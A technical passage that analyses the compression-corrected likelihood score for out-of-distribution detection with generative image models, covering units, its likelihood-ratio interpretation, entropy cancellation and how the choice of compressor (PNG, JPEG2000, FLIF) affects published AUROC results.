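The PixelCNN++ averages published by Serrà and colleagues may be in natural logarithms, although the paper gives the unit as bits per dimension. They report 2.21 for CIFAR-10 test images and write that their models matched the likelihoods in the literature. The PixelCNN of Zhang and colleagues used 3.12 bits for the same images, and none of the neural compressors in their comparison used fewer. Converting 2.21 from natural logarithms gives 3.19 bits, which is much closer to 3.12. The average for noise would then be 11.86 bits instead of 8.22. This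 is an inference from the size of the numbers, and it doesn't fit SVHN as well. The SVHN average would rise from 1.19 to 1.72 bits, still well below the 2.13 that Zhang and colleagues measured.

With the FLIF rates from the table, the order of the two datasets depends on the unit of the PixelCNN++ averages. Treating the averages as bits gives SVHN a score of −1.74 and CIFAR-10 a score of −1.98, which is the correct order. Converting them to bits first gives −1.21 and −1.00, which reverses it. It is unclear from the published figures which unit the paper used for its corrected scores, and Schirrmeister and colleagues write that they did not have access to the original training code and models. Their own reimplementation with Glow and PNG reached an AUROC of 0.754 on SVHN, so the improvement over plain likelihood does not seem to depend on a unit error.

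Compressing normalized pixels distorts the complexity estimate. Normalization usually subtracts the dataset's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which leaves most values between −2 and 2. Rounding them to whole numbers keeps only about five levels, so almost any picture compresses to a tiny file. Storing them as 32-bit floating-point numbers makes the file larger, because the compressor must also encode the extra digits that the division produced. *The Signal in the Noise* avoids both problems by measuring PNG size after resizing but without normalization.

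Another risk is using a lossy setting, since formats such as JPEG2000 and WebP have both lossy and lossless modes. A lossy encoder saves space by discarding the fine detail that makes a complex image take many bits to store. The file then encodes a simpler image, and L(x) is too low by an amount that varies between images. Decompressing the file and comparing it with the input, as in the pseudocode, detects this error.

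The sign of the score differs between papers. Schirrmeister and colleagues subtract the reference model's log-likelihood from the trained model's, so low scores mark outliers. With PNG as the reference, their score is the negative of S, apart from the division by d. A user who copies their formula but flags high scores as outliers would turn an AUROC of 0.754 into 0.246.

Two quick tests catch many of these errors. The first is to score images of a single colour and images of uniform noise, which should both score higher than the training data. Serrà and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 1.000 on both for every combination of training set, model and compressor they tried, so a low value on either probably means a reversed sign. A mistake in the logarithm can pass this test. The second test, which can find that mistake, is to compare the model's average code length on in-distribution images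 with published values for the same architecture. For Glow on CIFAR-10, these are about 3.35 to 3.46 bits per dimension.

### The score as a likelihood ratio

Serrà and colleagues justify subtracting L(x) with a weight of exactly one by treating the compressor as a second probability model, M₀, and comparing it with the trained model, M.

Read as code lengths, the compressor's file sizes imply the distribution

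q(x) = 2^(−|C(x)|)

If no compressed file is the beginning of another, these values add up to at most 1 over all possible images (Kraft's inequality). The sum is less than 1 in practice because real compressors leave many strings of bits unused. Dividing q by its sum would make it a proper distribution, but this would only add the same constant to every image's log-probability, which does not affect the ranking.

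Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the image came from M₀ and not from M. In base-2 logarithms,

log₂ [P(M₀ | x) / P(M | x)] = log₂ q(x) − log₂ p(x) + log₂ [P(M₀) / P(M)]

The last term holds the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looks at the image. With equal priors it is zero. Substituting −|C(x)| for log₂ q(x) leaves

−log₂ p(x) − |C(x)| = d · S(x)

The corrected score is therefore the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, divided by the number of values in the image. This ratio has the same form as q(x)/p(x) in the Neyman–Pearson argument for Bishop's rule, but its q assigns higher probability to images that compress well instead of being uniform.

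The exponent in q(x) has to be the total number of bits. Serrà and colleagues write the probability as 2^(−L(x)) but define L(x) in bits per dimension. Taken literally, this would give a typical CIFAR-10 image, at 4.19 bits per dimension, a probability of 0.055, and the probabilities of 19 such images would sum to more than 1. The correct exponent is 4.19 bits per dimension × 3,072 dimensions, or about 12,900 bits.

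The slip does not affect the ranking of images of equal size, but it changes how strong the evidence appears. Over 3,072 values, a score of −0.73 bits per value amounts to odds of roughly 2²²³⁰ to 1 in favour of the trained model, whereas reading it as −0.73 bits in total would give odds of about 5 to 3. Prior odds hardly matter on this scale, because even a million to one is only about 20 bits, which shifts S by 0.0065.

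Such large odds are not a reliable measure of confidence. The average SVHN image scores −0.54, which also favours the trained model by about 1,660 bits, although the model was not trained on house numbers. The score compares only the trained model and the compressor, neither of which was built to describe house numbers. A strongly negative score means that the trained model predicts the image much better than the compressor does, but the image may still come from outside the training distribution.

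### Occam's razor

Serrà and colleagues connect the ratio with Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler of two adequate explanations. Bayesian model comparison includes this preference automatically, because a flexible model has to spread its probability over everything it could describe. A narrower model concentrates its probability, so it assigns more to an input within its range. Here the compressor is the flexible model, able to describe any image, and the trained model is the narrow one.

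On this reading, an unfamiliar image scores high whether it is simple or complex. A simple image, such as a plain colour, has a high likelihood under the trained model, but the compressor encodes it in so few bits that it gives the image an even higher probability. A complex image has a low probability under both, but the compressor gives it the higher of the two because it is not specialized for photographs. Images like the training data should score low because the trained model predicts them better than the compressor does.

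The constant image and the noise in the worked cases behave as described, but ordinary photographs fit that description less well. The PixelCNN that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 encodes CelebA faces in 3.33 bits per dimension, while FLIF needs 4.44, so the trained model predicts these unfamiliar images better than the general-purpose compressor does. The average score for CelebA is therefore −1.11, slightly lower than the −1.07 for CIFAR-10 itself. What the model learned from one set of photographs evidently carries over to another, which the Occam argument does not account for.

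The formal analogy to Bayesian model comparison is also incomplete. In Bayesian model comparison, p(x | M) is an average over all possible settings of the model's parameters, weighted by their prior probability. This averaging penalizes needless flexibility. A trained Glow or PixelCNN++ instead gives a likelihood for the single setting that training found. The ratio is still a valid comparison of two fixed distributions, but it lacks the full Bayesian justification.

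### Running cost and remaining choices

The correction adds one file compression to a likelihood that the user has to compute anyway. Umapathi and colleagues timed it against three other methods using PixelCNN++ and photographic datasets. Two were their own methods, "stirring", which compares an image's likelihood with those of seven rotated or mirrored copies, and "shaking", which does the same with nine rearrangements of the image's parts. The third was a 2019 likelihood-ratio method that replaces the compressor with a second network trained on noisy copies of the training data.

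| Method | Time per image (ms) | Peak memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|
| Compression correction | 4.69 | 3,121 |
| Likelihood ratio with a second network | 7.95, plus training | 3,634 |
| Stirring | 14.07 | 3,143 |
| Shaking | 18.02 | 3,289 |

At these speeds, scoring 10,000 images takes about 47 seconds with the correction and 141 seconds with stirring. All the methods use similar amounts of memory except the one with a second network. The saving in training time may matter more than the milliseconds saved per image. The compressor needs no training, so a user can apply the correction to an existing model the same day. Schirrmeister and colleagues, who also used a second network as the reference, report that each experiment took 2 to 8 days on a single graphics card.

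Serrà and colleagues call the score "parameter-free" in their abstract and, more precisely, say in their conclusion that it has no hyperparameters beyond the choice of a generative model and a compression algorithm. The formula needs no tuning on OOD examples. With the 2019 likelihood-ratio method, by comparison, users must set the amount of noise and the strength of a penalty on the second network's weights.

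The two remaining choices can change the result considerably. Serrà and colleagues report that the AUROC on SVHN rose with the size of the Glow model, from 0.765 to 0.783 and then 0.950, and they say all three figures were computed with PNG. But 0.950 is their FLIF result for the largest model, and elsewhere they give 0.787 for the same model with PNG, so the jump seems to come from the compressor. With PNG throughout, doubling the number of flow steps from 16 to 32 per block made almost no difference on SVHN, and the AUROC on CelebA stayed at 0.794.

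A user also has to decide how to resize images, whether to add noise when evaluating a flow, and where to set the threshold. The formula also implicitly assumes a weight of 1 on L(x). This weight comes from treating the compressor's code lengths as log-probabilities, not from any measurement of the trained model.

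## What must be true for the subtraction to work

The corrected score subtracts one code length from another. Whether it ranks unfamiliar data above familiar data depends on how many bits the model and the compressor waste on each kind of data.

### How the entropy cancels

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal of likelihoods with a standard identity. Let Q be a source of data and Q(x) the probability it gives to x. For every x,

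−log₂ p(x) = −log₂ Q(x) + log₂ [Q(x) / p(x)]

Averaging over data from Q turns the first term on the right into the entropy of Q, written H(Q), and the second into a KL divergence:

average of −log₂ p(x) = H(Q) + KL(Q‖model)

The four-symbol source described earlier is a small instance, with 1.75 bits of entropy and 0.25 bits of KL divergence.

Only the KL term measures how badly the model fits Q. The entropy is a property of Q alone, and it can differ greatly between datasets. If P is the in-distribution source, the likelihood ranks the two datasets in the wrong order on average whenever

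H(Q) + KL(Q‖model) < H(P) + KL(P‖model)

This can happen even if the model fits Q far worse than it fits P, as long as Q has much lower entropy.

The compressor obeys the same identity, with its own KL term. Subtracting its average code length removes H(Q):

average of d · S(x) = KL(Q‖model) − KL(Q‖compressor)

The bit strings that a real compressor leaves unused still add only a constant. The cancellation also holds for flows, because adding uniform noise one pixel step wide does not change the entropy of pixel data.

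Call each KL term an excess, meaning the average number of bits spent beyond the entropy. OOD data score higher on average than in-distribution data if

KL(Q‖model) − KL(Q‖compressor) > KL(P‖model) − KL(P‖compressor)

The model's excess must increase more than the compressor's when going from familiar to unfamiliar data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give the simpler condition that the model should fit P well and the compressor's excess should be roughly no larger on Q than on P.

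The next table gives an example in total bits, without dividing by d.

| Data | Entropy | Model's excess | Compressor's excess | Model's code length | Compressed length | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 10 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 16 | −5 |
| Simple OOD | 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| Simple OOD, compressed badly | 3 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 13 | −6 |

Likelihood alone fails to detect the simple OOD data because the model encodes them in 7 bits, compared with 11 for data from its training distribution. Subtracting the compression length corrects this, giving the OOD data a score of +2 and the in-distribution data a score of −5. In the last row, the data and the model are the same, but the compressor wastes 10 bits on the OOD data instead of 2. The OOD score falls to −6, below the in-distribution score, and detection fails. With these numbers, the compressor can waste up to 9 bits on the OOD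 data before the order reverses.

The entropy of a real image dataset is unknown, so we can't calculate either excess separately. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem identify this as the obstacle to measuring how much each term contributes. We can still measure the difference between the two excesses, because it equals the average score. For the PixelCNN that Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor, this score averages −0.80 bits per dimension on SVHN, −1.07 on CIFAR-10 and −1.11 on CelebA. The condition holds for SVHN and narrowly fails for CelebA.

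### Is the compressor equally good on everything?

Serrà and colleagues describe the compressor as a universal model, suited to all possible inputs. If the compressor's excess were the same on every dataset, it would cancel when datasets are compared, and S would rank them only by how badly the generative model fits them.

At best, a compressor can exceed the source's entropy by the same amount across only a limited range of sources. For example, a source that always emits the same photograph has zero entropy, so the whole compressed file is excess, about 12,900 bits for a typical CIFAR-10 image.

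*Universal Codes as a Basis for Time Series Testing*, by Ryabko and Astola, uses universal codes for statistical tests. A code is universal if its excess per symbol shrinks to zero as the sequence grows, for any source that is stationary and ergodic (roughly, one whose statistics stay the same throughout and show up in any long enough sample). But a 32×32 color image has only 3,072 values, and its statistics depend on position. In aligned face images, for example, the eyes are always above the mouth.

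The published rates show that FLIF falls short of this ideal. Since the model's excess cannot be negative, the average scores above imply that FLIF wastes at least 0.80 bits per dimension on SVHN, 1.07 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on CelebA, which is at least a quarter of the average file in each case. These are minimums, so the true figures could be equal or different across the three datasets.

The two kinds of artificial image that Umapathi and colleagues used as counterexamples affect the score differently. Single-colour images compressed to nearly equal lengths but differed enormously in log-likelihood. Equal lengths are correct here, because a colour chosen at random from the 256³ possibilities takes 24 bits to encode, whichever colour it is. The model's excess, however, varies with the colour. These images break the correlation between likelihood and compressed length, but S still ranks them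 above typical photographs, as in the worked case of the constant image.

Images with a repeating sequence of colours are more damaging. Their compressed lengths ran from about 250 to 25,000 with little change in log-likelihood. If those lengths are in bits, the longest files are slightly larger than the uncompressed image, which takes 24,576 bits. A pattern that cycles through 16 colours needs only 16 × 24 = 384 bits for the colours, plus a short rule for repeating them. If a compressor uses thousands of bits on such an image, nearly all of them are unnecessary, as in the last row of the table. From the shortest length to the longest, S would fall by about 8 bits per dimension, even though the model assigns the images nearly the same likelihood.

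Taking the shortest of several compressed files did not solve the problem, because it helps only if at least one of the compressors can exploit the pattern. Umapathi and colleagues conclude that compressed length does not reliably estimate the code length of an unbiased, universal model for every type of image. Natural photographs followed the expected relation, so the assumption seems safer for them than for synthetic or highly regular images such as screenshots and test patterns.

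### Is the right weight exactly one?

If the user multiplies the compressed length by a weight w before subtracting it, the average score in total bits becomes

(1 − w) · H(Q) + KL(Q‖model) − w · KL(Q‖compressor)

The entropy disappears only when the weight w is 1. A smaller weight leaves some of the original bias towards simple data, and a larger one creates the opposite bias, making complex data look familiar.

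This argument for a weight of one does not account for the compressor's excess length over the entropy, which can also depend on the entropy. If a compressor always produces files 25% longer than the entropy, subtracting the full file length removes too much. A weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8 would cancel the entropy exactly.

Changing the weight can correct the ordering for one dataset but reverse it for another. With w = 2, the badly compressed data in the table score 7 − 26 = −19 and the in-distribution data 11 − 32 = −21, so the badly compressed data correctly score higher. But complex OOD data with an entropy of 14 bits, a model excess of 4 and a compressor excess of 6 are detected only at the original weight. At w = 1 they score 18 − 20 = −2, above the in-distribution score of −5. At w = 2 they score 18 − 40 = −22, below the in-distribution score of −21, so S misses them.

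The measured rates show the same conflict. With the PixelCNN and FLIF figures, the average SVHN image scores above the average CIFAR-10 image only if w is greater than about 0.79, and the average CelebA image does so only if w is less than 0.84. At w = 0.8 both score above CIFAR-10, but by only 0.01 to 0.02 bits per dimension, little more than the rounding error in the published rates. A user could tune w on examples of OOD data, but the method's main practical advantage is that it needs no such examples.

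### From averages to single inputs

A detector usually has to judge one image at a time, and a higher average score for OOD images does not guarantee that most of them score higher than in-distribution images. Suppose every in-distribution image scores −5, nine out of ten OOD images score −6, and the tenth scores +74. The OOD average is +2, but the AUROC is 0.1.

In a section added after publication, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem bound the gap between averages and single inputs with Chebyshev's inequality. They apply it to the log-likelihood, to show that a failure on average can be a failure on most inputs, but the same steps work for S. Draw one OOD image and one in-distribution image independently, and let μ be the average difference between their scores and σ² the sum of the two variances. If μ is positive, then

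AUROC ≥ 1 − σ²/μ²

The AUROC is at least 0.75 when μ is 2σ, and at least 0.95 when μ is about 4.5σ. This bound is conservative. If the difference were Gaussian, a μ of 2σ would give an AUROC of 0.98. Both μ and σ can be computed from the scores on test data, but anyone with those data can also compute the AUROC directly.

A different guarantee covers single in-distribution inputs rather than averages. Ryabko and Astola test whether data come from a known source by computing the same quantity as S in total bits, the negative log-probability minus the compressed length. They reject the source when this exceeds log₂(1/α), and prove that the false alarm rate is then at most α for any compressor. Every input above the threshold has p(x) < α · 2^(−|C(x)|). By Kraft's inequality the values 2^(−|C(x)|) add up to at most 1, so the total probability of all such inputs is below α.

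*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the special case of random bits, where any code fixed in advance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of shortening them by more than 20 bits. A difference of 20 bits barely changes the score of a 32×32 colour image, so if the model were exact, practically no in-distribution image would score noticeably above zero.

The guarantee assumes that the model is the true source. If the model underestimates the probability of some familiar images by up to m bits, the bound weakens to 2^(m−k). For a neural network, m could be in the hundreds or thousands. The guarantee also limits only false alarms, not missed detections. Ryabko and Astola prove that missed detections disappear as the sample grows if the compressor is a universal code, the known source has finite memory, and the alternative is stationary and ergodic. None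 of this is assured for a PNG file of one small image, and the average SVHN image scores below zero.

### When a likelihood ratio is the best test

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is the best test for whether x came from Q rather than from the true in-distribution P. S uses the trained model for P and the compressor's implied distribution for Q, so it is the optimal test if the model matches P exactly and unfamiliar inputs follow the compressor's distribution.

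*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much the result depends on the assumed OOD distribution. In-distribution data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Ranking by likelihood under a perfect model of the in-distribution data flags points far from zero in either direction and gives an AUROC of 0.855. The true ratio of OOD to in-distribution density rises steadily with x, so ranking by x is best and gives 0.921. A user who wrongly expected OOD data around −2 would rank in the opposite direction and get 0.079, far worse than with the likelihood alone.

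Li and colleagues point out that a density model may have to fit the data worse to rank inputs better. Moving the model's mean towards minus infinity makes its density fall steadily as x increases over the data, which gives the optimal AUROC but a useless model. Similarly, as they degraded a Gaussian mixture model of image features from a classifier trained on ImageNet, its fit to in-distribution data worsened while its detection of OOD data steadily improved. They conclude that estimating p(x) is a different problem from deciding whether x is OOD, and that the second requires a ratio. Zhang and Wischik's *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* likewise defends the likelihood ratio as a principled method, not just a repair for a broken one.

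The compressor's distribution is an odd guess about unfamiliar data, though. Sampling from it would mean feeding random bits to the decompressor and keeping any valid images that came out. The average SVHN image, a photo of a house number, scores −0.54 with Glow and FLIF, or about −1,660 bits in total. By the false-alarm argument, with the roles of model and compressor exchanged, random bits would decode to an image scoring that low with a probability of at most 2^(−1660). House numbers are therefore very unlike the unfamiliar data for which S is optimal.

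S can still detect samples from Q when the compressor describes Q poorly, because the condition on excesses requires only that the compressor not get much worse, relative to the model, when the data changes from P to Q. But S is optimal only for OOD data drawn from the compressor's own distribution. For other OOD data, a different reference may do better.

### Does the score depend on how the data are represented?

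Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* against using density to measure familiarity, even when the model is perfect. Density depends on the coordinates that describe the data. An invertible change of coordinates, such as a normalizing flow, lowers the density wherever it stretches the space.

The new coordinates contain the same information as the old ones, so Le Lan and Dinh argue that an ideal detector should classify each point the same way in both coordinate systems. Density thresholds do not meet this requirement. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for a strictly positive density, a continuous invertible map can give the points almost any chosen densities, including ones that reverse their order. In two or more dimensions, another map can swap the densities of one normal point and one outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

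They illustrate the problem with a picture of 125 × 125 pixels. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black within a range of 10 in each colour channel. About one in a thousand is white, within a range of 1. A viewer would call the white pixels the anomalies. But the white pixels occupy a thousandth of the volume in colour space that the black ones do, so their density is the same, and a density threshold flags only a few pixels of one dark grey.

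A ratio of two densities avoids this, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor. For this reason, Le Lan and Dinh call density ratios promising, and they list the compressor of Serrà and colleagues as one possible denominator. Le Lan and Dinh add that the user still has to guess how anomalies are distributed.

Using a compressor to estimate the background distribution makes the score depend on the representation again. The cancellation requires the same background distribution in both coordinate systems, but PNG's implied distribution favours images that are smooth in the usual pixel order. If a user scrambles the pixels before running PNG, neighbouring values no longer resemble each other and the file grows. The model's likelihood, carried over correctly, stays the same, so S changes even though scrambling is invertible. The score is therefore independent of coordinates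 only after the user has fixed the format that the compressor receives. For photographs, the usual pixel grid is a natural choice. For tables or EEG channels, where the order of columns may be arbitrary, it is much less clear what to compress.

The objection is also weaker for pixels than for continuous data because, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge, relabeling discrete values does not change their probabilities. The probabilities still depend on which inputs count as distinct. Rounding pixels to 7 bits or shrinking an image merges many inputs into one, which changes both their probabilities and their compressed lengths.

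### Is the model wrong, or the rule?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, show that for essentially any score, including one computed from the exact in-distribution density, there is some OOD source that the score detects no better than chance. Such a source keeps the distribution of the score the same but changes which data appear at each score value. In their example, the in-distribution data form a round Gaussian cloud in two dimensions, and the OOD source reflects every point from the second and fourth quadrants into the first and third. This leaves half the plane empty, but each reflected point has the same in-distribution density as the original, so a density threshold cannot tell the two sources apart. The same construction applies to S, because a source could produce only some of the images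 at each value of S while keeping the distribution of S the same. A claim that S works therefore means little unless it specifies which OOD data S should detect.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath then dispute a common explanation of the reversal. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) argue in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the region where a model's density is highest may not coincide with its typical set, the region from which nearly all its samples come. On one reading of this idea, house numbers could have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 and still almost never occur. Zhang and colleagues find it more plausible that the true distribution gives house numbers no probability, because nobody would expect to draw one from the CIFAR-10 source even in an infinite sample. If so, a perfect model would detect every house number from its likelihood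 alone, and the error must lie in the trained model.

A tiny error in the model can make it rank every OOD item as more likely than every familiar one. Suppose the familiar data P is uniform over a million items and the OOD data Q is uniform over 10,000 others. A model that moves 1% of its probability from P to Q gives each item in Q a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each item in P only 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. Its average log-likelihood on familiar data is still only about 0.01 nats below the ideal, and 99% of its samples come from P. If Q has just 100 items, moving 0.01% is enough, and the loss is about 0.0001 nats. Simple images plausibly form such a small group, since there are far fewer smooth images than textured ones. A good likelihood on test data therefore does not guarantee that the model handles simple OOD images correctly.

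A reference model can correct this error if it gives each item in the small group more probability than each item in the large group. Suppose a reference splits its probability equally between the two groups. Each item in Q then gets 0.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the ratio of reference to model is 50, or 5.6 bits in favour of OOD. For items in P the ratio is about one half, or −1 bit. A uniform reference over all 1,010,000 items would not help, because it would subtract the same constant from every score and leave their order unchanged. A compressor is closer to the first reference, since it gives short codes to simple images.

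Le Lan and Dinh question the assumption that the two sources do not overlap. Adding any Gaussian noise to either dataset makes its density positive everywhere, and in many applications anomalies occasionally occur in the training distribution. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath themselves call the assumption untestable. In reply to the argument about coordinates, they note that a point with zero density keeps zero density under any invertible map, so changing the representation cannot make it look familiar. Both arguments are valid but start from different assumptions about the true density.

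The entropy identity holds in either case, so it cannot settle the dispute. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that if the model were perfect and the sources did not overlap, KL(Q‖model) would be infinite and the average log-likelihood of OOD data would be minus infinity. Measured likelihoods are nowhere near that low, which they take as a sign that poor fit may be part of the problem. A short average code for SVHN requires a small KL term as well as low entropy, and that term would be very large if the model had excluded house numbers.

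Earlier researchers had also expected such errors. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives the example of a Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood to data it cannot describe. The fitted density is highest at zero, where there is hardly any data. Maximum likelihood tends to produce this kind of error because it penalizes a model heavily for giving too little probability to training data but only slightly for placing some elsewhere.

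If model error is the cause, a better model should remove the need for a correction. Some evidence supports this. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath trained PixelCNN++ directly to assign lower likelihoods to chosen OOD images, and its likelihoods on in-distribution data stayed high. The architecture can therefore represent a model without the reversal, but ordinary training does not produce one. Their method needs examples of the OOD data, however, and improving the fit alone does not seem to be enough. Li and colleagues trained flows of several sizes on CelebA and found that those with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10.

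Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also report a case in which a worse model was better at detecting out-of-distribution images. They treated a pretrained Glow model as the true source, so that its density was known exactly, and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples for only 50 epochs. The second model used 3.67 bits per dimension on test samples, compared with 3.45 for the true source, but its AUROC on CelebA was 0.98, compared with 0.96. Its code lengths were longer than the true source's on both datasets, and the increase was larger on CelebA. For S, the corresponding quantity is how much more the model's excess grows than the compressor's. Neither a better likelihood nor a smaller compressed file guarantees that this difference will increase.

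## Choosing the compressor or another reference model

The formula for S doesn't specify which general-purpose code to subtract, and the choice can determine whether the method works. For a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, changing only the compressor raises the AUROC on MNIST from 0.493, no better than guessing, to 0.997. Serrà and colleagues compared three image formats. Other groups have replaced the compressor with a second neural network.

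### How PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF compress

For each row of an image, a PNG encoder picks one of five rules for predicting values, such as copying the value to the left or the value above, and stores only the difference between the prediction and the true value. It then replaces repeated stretches of bytes with pointers to earlier copies, and gives the most common symbols the shortest codewords. PNG can therefore exploit smoothness, flat areas and exact repetition. It predicts each colour channel only from that same channel, so it misses most of what the red, green and blue channels have in common.

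In its lossless mode, JPEG2000 first converts red, green and blue into one channel for brightness and two for colour differences. A wavelet transform then splits each channel into a half-size version and the detail needed to restore the full size, and repeats this on the half-size version. A smooth image takes few bits because its detail values are close to zero, while a sharp edge takes more because it leaves large values at several scales. The format has no pointers to earlier data, so exact repetition of a pattern does little to shrink the file.

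FLIF (Free Lossless Image Format) also separates brightness from colour and predicts each pixel from its neighbours. Its encoder then builds a decision tree for each image, which sorts pixels by their surroundings and keeps separate statistics for each branch. The encoder stores this tree in the file along with the pixels. The tree lets FLIF adapt to more kinds of local structure than PNG can, which helps explain why FLIF's files for CIFAR-10 are so much smaller.

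### Do better compressors detect better?

Serrà and colleagues used OpenCV for PNG and JPEG2000, and FLIF's own program for FLIF. On many datasets the choice of compressor made no difference. For models trained on CIFAR-10, all three compressors gave an AUROC of at least 0.994 on Constant, Noise, Omniglot, MNIST and FashionMNIST. For models trained on FashionMNIST, only MNIST was difficult. The table shows the remaining results.

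| Training data | OOD data | Glow, PNG | Glow, JPEG2000 | Glow, FLIF | PixelCNN++, PNG | PixelCNN++, JPEG2000 | PixelCNN++, FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 | 0.821 | 0.687 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 | 0.787 | 0.965 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 | 0.583 | 0.514 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 | 0.756 | 0.640 | 0.776 |
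| CIFAR-10 | FaceScrub | 0.750 | 0.797 | 0.859 | 0.710 | 0.704 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 | 0.657 | 0.735 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | TrafficSign | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.870 |

Serrà and colleagues suggest that better compressors will make S more reliable, though they ask for a more thorough test. Their results support this only weakly. FLIF produced the shortest file for almost every image, so by that reasoning it should lead in every row. With Glow, it leads in three of the seven rows and JPEG2000 leads in the other four. Over the six rows for CIFAR-10, Glow averages 0.78 with PNG and 0.84 with either JPEG2000 or FLIF. With PixelCNN++, all three compressors average between 0.73 and 0.74, so the best compressor brings almost no gain overall.

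In two cases the correction did worse than no correction. PixelCNN++ with FLIF scored 0.589 on TinyImageNet, compared with 0.642 for the likelihood alone. The paper calls this the only exception, but PixelCNN++ with JPEG2000 also did worse on CIFAR-100, scoring 0.514 with the correction and 0.526 without it.

A better compressor can make detection worse. Suppose the model needs 11 bits for a familiar input and 7 for an unfamiliar one. Compressor A needs 16 and 11 bits, so the scores are −5 and −4, and the unfamiliar input correctly scores higher. Compressor B needs 12 and 11 bits. Its files are never longer than A's, but the scores become −1 and −4, so the unfamiliar input wrongly scores lower. A shorter file raises an input's score, which helps detection if the input is unfamiliar but hurts it if the input is familiar.

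This may explain JPEG2000's uneven results. MNIST digits are thin white strokes on black, which consist almost entirely of sharp edges, so a wavelet coder probably uses too many bits on them for the compressed length to reflect how simple they are. House numbers are often blurry, with gentle changes of brightness that suit wavelets, and JPEG2000 has the highest AUROC there. Serrà and colleagues left such cases for future work.

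### A labelling error in the published results

Two other tables in the same paper label Glow's AUROC of 0.950 on SVHN as a PNG result, but it is the FLIF result. In the table that also reports compressed length alone, all 22 corrected scores, for eleven datasets and two models, equal the FLIF scores to three decimal places, which is too exact a match to be a coincidence. In the table of model sizes, only the largest Glow's scores match the FLIF scores this exactly. The middle-sized Glow's scores are within 0.005 of the largest model's PNG scores on every dataset, so they probably do come from PNG.

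Later experiments with PNG agree with the lower figure. *The Signal in the Noise* reports 0.782 for this pair and Kim and Yoon report 0.794, using different kinds of flow. Schirrmeister and colleagues got 0.754 with Glow and 0.823 with PixelCNN++. They learned from Serrà and colleagues that the original scores came from comparing OOD test images with in-distribution training images, so the original AUROCs are not strictly comparable with later ones, which come from held-out images. A user of PNG should expect about 0.8 on this pair rather than 0.95.

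### Taking the shortest of several files

Serrà and colleagues also tried running several compressors on each image and keeping the smallest result:

L′(x) = min(L₁(x), L₂(x), …)

L′ is still a valid code length if the file begins with a marker that identifies the program that made it. With three programs, the marker takes 2 bits, which is less than 0.001 bits per dimension for a 32×32 colour image. S can therefore still be interpreted as a likelihood ratio.

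The variant helps when the compressors have different strengths. For example, PNG's pointers may give the shorter file for a screenshot with repeated icons, while FLIF gives the shorter one for a photograph. Serrà and colleagues saw no clear difference between L and L′ because FLIF almost always produced the shortest file. The rule also selects the compressor with the smallest file, which is not necessarily the one that gives the best detection. With Glow on TinyImageNet, JPEG2000 reached 0.875 and FLIF 0.716, but L′ would nearly always use the FLIF length.

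### Which compressor to use now

FLIF's developers have stopped work on it and recommend JPEG XL, a newer international standard. JPEG XL's lossless mode is partly based on FLIF and also fits a decision tree to each image, which makes it the closest replacement. Another option is lossless WebP, which chooses a prediction rule for each block of the image, removes some of the correlation between colour channels and, like PNG, replaces repeated data with pointers to earlier copies. Both formats have maintained encoders.

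Nobody seems to have published AUROCs for S with JPEG XL or lossless WebP, so FLIF's results may not carry over to them. PNG is the sensible choice for comparison with published results, since most later papers use it. With any format, the user should record the encoder's version and effort setting, because a new version can produce smaller files, which shifts the scores and makes an old threshold unreliable.

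### Small images and unusual data

A header of fixed size does not change the ranking, but compressors also store data whose size varies between images. PNG often stores a table of codewords, and FLIF stores its decision tree. A 60-byte table would add 0.16 bits per dimension for a 32×32 colour image and 0.61 for a 28×28 grey one. In the worked case with Glow and FLIF, the average SVHN image scored only 0.19 above the average CIFAR-10 image, so overhead of this size can matter. For a photograph of a million pixels, the same table would add less than 0.001.

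Small inputs also give an adaptive compressor little data to learn from. It has to estimate the image's statistics from scratch using only a few thousand values, and it has already encoded most of the image by the time it has done so.

Other kinds of data may have no suitable compressor, which *The Signal in the Noise* describes as a severe limitation of the method. DNA, for example, uses four letters, A, C, G and T, so simple storage takes 2 bits per letter. The share of G and C in bacterial genomes ranges from 16.5% to 75%, but even at 16.5%, the entropy of independently drawn letters is 1.65 bits per letter. For a fragment of 250 letters, a perfect code for letter frequencies would therefore save only 88 bits, or 11 bytes. A general-purpose compressor could easily use that much to describe the frequencies. L(x) would then be nearly the same for every such fragment, and subtracting it would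 change almost nothing.

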